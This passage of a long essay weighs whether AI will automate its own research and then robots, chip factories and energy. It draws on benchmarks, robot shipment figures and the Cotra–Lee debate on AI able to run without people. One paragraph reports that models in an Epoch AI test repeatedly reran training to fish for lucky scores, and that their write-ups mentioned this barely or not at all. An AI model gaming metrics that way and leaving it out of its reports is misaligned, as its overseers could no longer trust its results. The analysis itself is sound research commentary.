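A task is not yet automated if someone who delegates it to AI may still have to check the result and step in when the AI gets stuck. Removing that need is roughly what remains before Level 5. Even if AI could do every task alone, people might still have to decide which tasks to set and how to fit the results together. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, but he thinks the work between tasks will keep people in the process because it is essential and hard to formalise. He welcomes this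 bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the work.

Automating a process may also fail to speed up progress. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could widen that gap if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

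Faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan defines more strictly than usual, as a closed loop without people. AI could speed up human researchers for years without being able to replace them. In a post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI agreed that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". Even a closed loop could fizzle, for example because its returns are too low. Narayanan's own reason for thinking so is that the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the AI.

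The chain helps guard against reading too much into a rising line on a chart, but its steps don't have to happen in that order. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress sped up while Level 5 was still at zero. In May, METR had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. People can remain essential to research that is already moving much faster, and Narayanan's argument doesn't establish how fast it can go before they hold it back. His software precedent also concerns benefits to users, which are hard to see. AI laboratories can at least measure whether the next model is better, although mostly on tasks with clear answers.

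### Telling a one-off speed-up from a loop

If AI tools doubled the pace of research and never raised it again, every year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. In a feedback loop, better models would keep raising the pace, and successive years might bring two, three and then five years of progress. The first year looks the same in both cases, and METR's measurement of Anthropic covers only about one year.

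Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If the robot's reach stays the same, the gains end once it has cleared the low branches. A self-reinforcing loop requires each robot to help build one that reaches higher. So it matters whether new models can solve kinds of research problems that old ones couldn't, or only solve the same kinds more cheaply.

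Several measurements would come out differently in the two cases:

| Measurement | One-off speed-up | Loop that feeds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores, allowing for growth in computing | Rise steadily at the new rate | Rise faster with each generation of models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falls more slowly once the backlog is used up | Keeps falling fast as AI finds new training methods |
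| Research done with the newest model and with the previous one, on the same chips | Little difference | A clear gain from each new model |
| Work that people still do | They keep choosing what to try | AI takes over those choices too |

The comparison on the same chips would be the most informative, because it separates the effect of better AI from that of more hardware. A laboratory could run this comparison by giving a new model to some research teams a few weeks before the others. It would still have to judge the value of what each team produced, since counting lines of code or tokens would bring back the problems Kwa describes.

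Current evidence on the last row favours a one-off speed-up, or at least a loop that is still weak. In April Anthropic said its acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement and fell well short of a lasting doubling caused by AI. But code merged per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

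The measurements may become less reliable as the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the pace of research rose with each new model, that would show only that AI progress feeds back into AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, this feedback would also have to pass the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. In the summer, they roughly estimated that it was about three-fifths of the way to that threshold.

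## From skill at checkable tasks to general superintelligence

An AI could be able to take over AI research without being able to run a hospital or win an election. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calls an AI that could take over AI research a Superhuman AI Researcher, and one that could do all white-collar work a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects the second to follow quickly from the first, because a laboratory could use the superhuman researcher to build better AI. If he is wrong, an intelligence explosion in a data centre might produce a machine that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at getting robots and power stations built. The power reading of the practical singularity argument would then be much easier to defend.

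### Mathematics as a preview

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that automated research will then fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

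He changed his mind mostly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Williams points out that expert forecasters had given this a 2.3% chance three years earlier. By the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

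Patel expects AI research to go the same way because here too a computer can check the result and an AI can try again as many times as needed. Just as a computer can check whether a proof is valid, it can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss on text the model hasn't seen. He thinks progress in AI research comes largely from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, which current models do very well. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention, was already in use, and a friend of his at an AI company believes somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

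That is easier to see in hindsight. Researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas that looked just as promising, and nobody has counted how many of those combinations would have failed.

Patel also responds to Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies want a recipe that works. A better training method is useful as soon as somebody runs it, while new mathematics can take longer to find a use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results in mathematics, though he expects uses to follow once people understand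 the ideas.

Data from mathematics support Patel's view of how sudden progress can be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, during the wave of AI results, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

Patel concedes too much when he grants that AI has been disproportionately good at finding counterexamples, where one case is enough to refute a general claim. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a share of 21% in OpenAI's October release.

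That release also shows how much it matters that failed attempts are cheap. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even with so many failures, the method is good value at that price, provided something can identify the successes. Computer-checked certificates covered 42% of the results.

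### Whether AI research is as easy to check

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that somebody has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it. She wrote that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures an AI can pursue without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good metrics already exist, such as pretraining loss. He also proposes timing how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen, and testing whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity.

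Epoch AI has come close to testing his claim directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compares the gain with that from a recently published human method that the model had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

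The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model attempts a problem and gets feedback, such as an error message from a crashed program. The same model then rescores every token of its attempt given the feedback, and training moves its original probabilities towards the revised ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses a model's own attempts but learns little from each beyond whether it passed. An older technique, distillation, gives detailed guidance but needs a stronger model as the teacher. The new method combines the advantages of both, so it is the kind of discovery Patel expects AI to make.

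GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). The reruns appear only in passing in Fable 5's write-up and not at all in Sol's. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to have memorised the human paper and still did not match its result, so the models also had difficulty carrying out a good idea.

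This counts against Patel, at least for models of mid-2026, because the task had a fixed metric and allowed repeated attempts. But training scores vary from run to run, unlike the results of a proof checker in mathematics. Suppose an AI tests 4,000 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of beating the old method by luck. About 200 will look like discoveries. Rerunning those 200 would leave about ten, and another round would probably leave one or none. Noise is therefore manageable when runs are cheap. A leading laboratory could afford 4,000 attempts even at $5,000 each, or $20 million in total, but not thousands of the full-scale tests that some methods need.

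Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no single metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about models for tabular data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, because the original papers are unpublished, and its reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

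The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their initial hypotheses were close to those of the human researchers. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small, badly designed tests, and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

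The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question, so they may have been harsher than strangers would have been. But the flaws they describe are too basic for harshness to explain the rejections. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws, which slightly helps Patel's case, because a laboratory could train agents against a reliable AI judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out, however, that both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done just as well.

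How much these results weaken Patel's forecast depends on how much of AI development is open-ended research rather than steady improvement on fixed measures, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the split. The sample is also tiny. If an agent had the same 9% chance of success on a research question as OpenAI's model had on a mathematical problem, four attempts would all fail about 68% of the time. Two models on Epoch AI's task and two research papers therefore cannot rule out an AI that succeeds once in eleven tries, which might be enough for a laboratory that can run thousands. A 9% success rate would be much less impressive on the research papers, though, because small teams wrote them in months, while specialists had failed to solve the mathematical problems for years or decades.

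### Reed's objection

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may fully automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an AI that improved itself against tests inside a laboratory would get steadily better at those tests, which need not make it generally superintelligent.

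Reed thinks AI gets good at what it practises and at little else. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but regularly lost at noughts and crosses. Companies now train models in practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. One supplier describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure.

Reed adds that models have nothing to practise on for most kinds of work. Programming is the exception because people have posted the code itself on the internet, whereas most of what they have posted about negotiating or running a company is description and advice. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. By this argument, even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would not improve at work for which it has no examples.

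Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, for two reasons. First, an AI that has never run a company can't tell whether its simulated company behaves like a real one. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them, so even a perfect simulator would lack the answer. Reed concludes that AI will reach superintelligence in most fields only by repeatedly attempting real work in them.

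This supports the growth reading better than chips and robots do. Reed argues that the self-improvement loop has to pass through the outside world because that is where AI can get the practice it needs. His argument is also more about customers, patients and voters than about machinery, so mature robots would not remove the obstacle, and AI could get past much of it without robots.

Reed cites Patel, once an ally, for the idea that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment. Patel still agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything. When a reader told him that AI at work was nothing like what his essay described, he answered that GPT-6 cannot edit his videos but does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. He thinks the progress would be general because past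 breakthroughs were. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for writing and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models became useful in many other fields.

He also has an answer about data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher presumably could too.

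The study is good evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't bear on Reed's main point, because filtering can only find useful records that are already in a large collection. If nobody recorded how a surgeon decided where to cut, filtering can't supply that information.

Reed's argument is weakest where it relies on a sealed data centre. AI companies sell their models, so the models already work in thousands of real businesses, although customers may refuse to share what happens there. The companies also buy training environments. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists to turn their work into these environments, including tasks as narrow as a cross-border leveraged buyout. AI agents now help build them, for instance by interviewing the specialists. If agents cut an engineer's week of work to an hour, the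 piecemeal progress that Reed describes could still be very fast. It would also be uneven, and invertedpassion expects any resulting superintelligence to be "jagged", far above people in some skills and behind them in others.

### How uneven the best models are

If past progress has been as general as Patel thinks, the best models should have few odd weaknesses left. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) looks for such weaknesses with simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It includes only questions that at least one model in a panel got wrong and at least three of four people got right. The final test has 136 of these questions, each with three close variants.

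The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter measure, a model must answer all four versions of a question correctly four times in a row, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The same models averaged 86% on this measure. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer all sixteen correctly only about 61% of the time. The 86% average is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

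These results only mildly favour Reed's picture of uneven ability. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had failed, which makes AI look worse, and discarded those that people found hard, which makes people look better. Even so, individual people got only 91% right, and their consistency was not tested by asking them the same question four times. More capable models also tend to be more reliable, which is what Patel would expect if progress were general. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 80 percentage points down to under 8.

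*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) offers stronger support for Reed. Its 85 problems require looking at an image repeatedly, for example to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 11%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strength in programming and reasoning. Newer models have come out since that test in July 2026, but models at the time clearly lacked ordinary visual skill even when they were very good at checkable symbolic work.

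Patel's video-game test could do more to settle the matter. Reed argues that automated researchers could not develop a method for learning on the job, because they would have no varied set of problems to try it on. Unfamiliar games would provide one, and they are cheap and keep score. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, whose low estimate of research returns came from chess programs, expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027. The amount of practice the AI needed would be the informative figure. If it learned each new game in about the time a person takes, Reed's claim that skill comes only from practice on the task would look much weaker, at least for tasks with a clear score.

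### Practice in the physical world

Physical skills seem harder to gain in this way, because a laboratory can copy a program a million times at almost no cost but can't do the same with a physical setting such as a kitchen. Suppose a robot needs a million attempts to learn a five-minute task. One robot working day and night would take nine and a half years, but a thousand robots sharing what they learned would take three and a half days. For short tasks, time is a small obstacle compared with the price of the robots, breakages and the work of setting up each new attempt.

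Reed's case against simulation is also weaker here. Nobody can calculate what customers will want next year, but the physics of cloth stays the same whoever is folding it. A simulator can get friction and contact wrong, and engineers would have to correct it against real trials, but they can measure what they need.

More robots don't shorten a test whose result is slow to appear. It may take years to find out whether a repaired bridge holds or a new factory process damages its machines, and a thousand simultaneous trials take as long as one. A fast learner would need fewer rounds of trials, but it couldn't shorten each round. In much of industry, tests take days or weeks rather than years.

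Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so he must think something other than simple dexterity will take longest. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even on Kokotajlo's view, a superintelligence learning physical work by trial and error would need many robots to practise with, and at first it would have only those that people had already built.

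## Robots, chip factories and energy

Robots, chip factories and power stations already do a great deal of work, but they all need people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests measuring this dependence by asking how far an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. For every major industry, the answer has always been 100%. Tractors, for example, multiply what a farmer can grow, but they produce nothing without drivers.

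Cotra calls an industry "adequate" once machines could produce something without people, however slowly. The industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would produce more without people. A "mature" technology could be at any of these three levels. To outlive humanity, an AI would need at least adequacy at every stage of Smith's production chain, from mines to data centres. An AI that still had people working for it could manage with less automation.

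### General-purpose robots

A mature general-purpose robot would do most manual jobs about as well as a person, for less money, and would last long enough to repay its cost. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but few of these robots come close to that standard. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The firm's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped over 40,000 in the first half, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), so the first-half total is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

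Most of these robots don't work in factories. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops. In an Epoch AI report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. They don't trust the trend, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers bought the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms have been useful in factories for decades, and their annual output doubles only about every eight years.

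In October Tesla announced that it had begun early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. Elon Musk said that outside customers would have to wait until about the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The robot's hands, durability and AI all need more work, and one aim is a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. Tesla's results gave no production figures for Optimus (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*), and Musk expects output to depend on the scarcest of about 10,000 parts.

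Robot hands are difficult to build partly because they need a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands that Inference Magazine cites had 17 and 94 sensors. Even a perfect control program written by a superintelligence would not improve such a hand's sense of touch. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding work on artificial skin and muscles. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts for these projects, but somebody would still have to make samples and test them through a month of hard use.

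In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that robot hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a machine, the hardware is good enough for that job and only the control is missing. A reader of Inference Magazine adds that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, so an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should learn faster than that.

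This argument is good on what a robot can do, but it doesn't cover how long the robot lasts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, so a robot that wore out after a month would never earn back its price.

Even if better software made humanoids useful overnight, companies would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly they could if demand took off at the end of 2027 and ordinary managers and workers ran the expansion. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China when money isn't a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current world output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

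They conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Better hands would make this harder, so the robots that are easiest to mass-produce may be the clumsier ones. Optimus has about 50 actuators (the motors that move its joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

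### Chip factories

Chip factories are probably nowhere near adequacy in Cotra's sense, although they are so automated that they can look almost mature. In his debate with her in Asterisk, Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because it depends on what thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

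New chip factories are also slow to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Robot parts are more like cars than chips in this respect. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and don't require a clean room.

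Cotra thinks commercial pressure will push the industry towards automation, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee wonders whether labour is what limits production. A factory without staff would save on wages, but it might not make chips much faster. He accepts that more factories would be very profitable, and suspects that specialists' unwritten knowledge is the scarce input.

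If Lee is right about that, AI could make a large difference once it had acquired the knowledge. TSMC has to train or relocate people for every new site, but it could copy a trained AI to all the new sites at once. Expansion would cost less, and a shortage of experts would no longer limit how many factories the company could build at the same time. Each factory would still take a long time to build, and each chip three months to make.

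### Energy

Energy needs the least new technology, because people already know how to build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so an AI would need abundant energy to grow but could keep running on a small part of the existing supply. It would still need robots to repair power lines and plants.

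Binder models what would happen if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. This is relatively slow because the industry is already large and expanding it takes a lot of capital. Without fossil fuels, the economy would take about two years to double instead of one.

His minimal solar power system, by contrast, could double in weeks. The two results are compatible because the four years start from today's industry, while the solar power system belongs to an economy that already has plenty of robots. Such a system's growth is limited by its energy payback time, the time it takes to generate as much energy as its construction used. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, for a payback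 time of ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than the panels could replace themselves. The essay allows for decades of engineering advances, so it offers little guidance about the first few years.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and other machines replace the workers and build more machines. Finally, extremely small machines, known as nanotechnology, build almost anything that physics allows.

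Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI might make individual workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. In a shorter version of the research note, Forethought says this could happen within a few years. The threefold gain looks generous because it comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, and the best firms may also have better machines or locations, which an AI giving instructions couldn't supply.

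For the second stage, Forethought makes two estimates of how long the number of robots would take to double. Both assume today's machinery and unlimited AI to run it. American manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of physical capital, so factories take about two years to produce as much value as their physical capital is worth. Running them day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less.

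The other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of manual work a year and so repays its price in five months. (Binder's payback time is only six weeks, mainly because his robot costs less than a third as much.) But the number of robots could double that quickly only if factories, which now take a year or two to build, were built in weeks. Allowing for construction time raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about one year. Forethought gives a doubling time of about a year in its main text and a few years in an appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

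Binder reaches a similar figure with input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests what it produces. Binder finds that if machines did all the work, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after accounting for construction delays.

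Most of the acceleration comes from reinvestment. Suppose $100 of machinery can produce $100 of new machinery a year after replacing whatever wears out. The stock doubles in a year if its owners reinvest everything, but takes almost four years to double if they reinvest only a fifth. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories would make little sense today because there would be nobody to staff them, a limit that robots would remove.

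Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method behind its first estimate, so its agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Both calculations also assume that AI can do all the work, which is much of what Lee disputes. A person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

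Forethought expects all this to come after the intelligence explosion because physical work is harder to automate. It covers a wider range of tasks, and data about it is expensive to collect. Growth would also be slower at first. AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do the same. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect robot would need years to build millions of them.

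This reverses the order in the practical singularity argument, because the intelligence explosion would come first and produce the engineers and robot controllers that make the other technologies mature. People should then expect robots to still be clumsy when an explosion begins, so clumsy robots would not be evidence that one is far away.

Events up to December 2026 fit Forethought's order better. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, while only a few thousand humanoids a year go to factories and warehouses. Forethought accepts the practical singularity argument's claim that physical change would lag behind, possibly by years, but disagrees about who would do the engineering in the meantime.

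### From a million robots to a billion

Ten doublings turn a million robots into about a billion. That takes ten years if the number doubles every year, or two and a half years if it doubles every three months. The doublings might speed up, because things usually become cheaper as companies make more of them. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories and labour can produce twice as many.

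Forethought uses cost data from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The table applies this to a million robots whose first doubling takes a year, with the three-month case for comparison:

| How the growth rate changes | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|
| Stays at one doubling a year | 10 years |
| Doubles after every five doublings | 7.5 years |
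| Doubles after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| Doubles after every doubling | 2 years |
| Stays at one doubling every three months | 2.5 years |

Breakdowns would slow all of this, so durability matters as much as the speed of the factories. Suppose robots build enough new ones to double their number every year, but half of the old ones wear out in that time. The total then grows by only 50% a year and takes 1.7 years to double. If robots last just one year, the total never grows.

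The first million humanoid robots may also take years to build. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 by 2030, growing by nearly 95% a year. If that growth continued, annual shipments would reach a million in about 2031 and a billion in about 2041. A superintelligence that arrived in 2028 would start with far fewer robots than one that arrived in 2035, but it might be able to increase production faster than IDC forecasts.

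### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Cotra calls the end of this process self-sufficient AI. In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined it as AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

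Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI could take over physical work once it is smart enough. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, a forum summary of an interview, reports that Cotra expects AI to outperform the best experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s. She thinks that one or two years later, it could be running chip factories, doing repairs and gathering raw materials without human labour. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years just to get from a good prototype robot to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

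Lee's figure for this step is not especially pessimistic. Counterpoint expects companies to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If annual production doubled every year from there, it would reach 100 million in about 11 years and a billion in a little over 14. Cotra's estimate is shorter partly because she thinks millions of robots would be enough, but going from 50,000 a year to 5 million within two years would still require production to double about every three and a half months. Her timeline is much more plausible if companies have already built most of the robots by then, and she does expect them to automate physical work and software at the same time.

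The rest of Lee's fifty years must be the time it takes to develop a good enough robot and eliminate the last human jobs. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids mainly lack good brains, as self-driving cars did. If so, better AI could make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human body works for decades and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth owning. Musk's remarks about Optimus give some support to both views, since he listed the AI along with the hands and the durability.

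Lee also expects people and machines to keep working together for a long time. In most jobs, a cheap specialised machine can do 95% to 99% of the work while a person does the rest, and a humanoid that could do everything would cost more. These workers would have to be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site. Lee guesses that even a society in which AI made all the decisions would need tens of millions of human workers.

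Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. That is a good answer to the claim that the last few tasks would prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't make AI self-sufficient. An economy twenty times the size of today's that needed people for one task in 20 would still stop if they all died. An industrial explosion could therefore happen decades before Lee's date for self-sufficient AI without proving him wrong.

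They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the kind that is lost when the chip specialists vanish in Lee's example. Cotra argues that companies will train AI on these skills because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI will be able to work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

The profit motive should work well at TSMC, but the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind a chip factory. Cotra's answer for these suppliers is that robots will learn a broad range of tasks together, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If Reed is right that AI gets good only at what it practises, that answer fails, and somebody would have to collect training data at every supplier. How quickly AI learns unfamiliar physical work is therefore better evidence about this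 dispute than the number of robots.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they weren't very good, would show he was wrong. Shipments almost quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, but he was thinking of robots that employers could use for a growing share of human work, and most of the new ones have other uses. He also wanted to see progress on cost and repairs. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs. She guesses it needs tens of millions today.

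### A shortcut through nanotechnology

Cotra sees another route to self-sufficient AI that might need almost no humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Forethought's third stage would then arrive early. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find an alternative to today's robots, but he thinks developing it might take decades.

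Forethought argues from biology that machines able to build a whole economy could multiply very quickly. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it considers days or weeks a reasonable limit on the machines' doubling time. Fruit flies prove that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody could design a machine that does so and can also make chips.

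JS Denain and Anson Ho criticise this step in particular in their Epoch AI essay on how little anyone has studied the difficulty of developing new technologies. Cotra has written that AI might invent molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of its takeoff, and they ask whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what prevents people from having it now. Economic growth is a poor guide here, because even a hundredfold rise in world output wouldn't show whether AI could build nanotechnology.

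Epoch AI notes that engineers have sometimes made useful estimates of this kind long in advance. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's calculation established only that spaceflight was possible. It could not show how long the engineering would take, and Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about time.

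Estimating whether a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years could still narrow their disagreement, and it wouldn't require predicting what a superintelligence would think of. If those systems could do it, a billion smarter ones could too. An estimate that they could not would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might succeed where they failed, but Cotra would then have to explain what the extra intelligence contributed.

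## Whether AI could do great harm before those technologies exist

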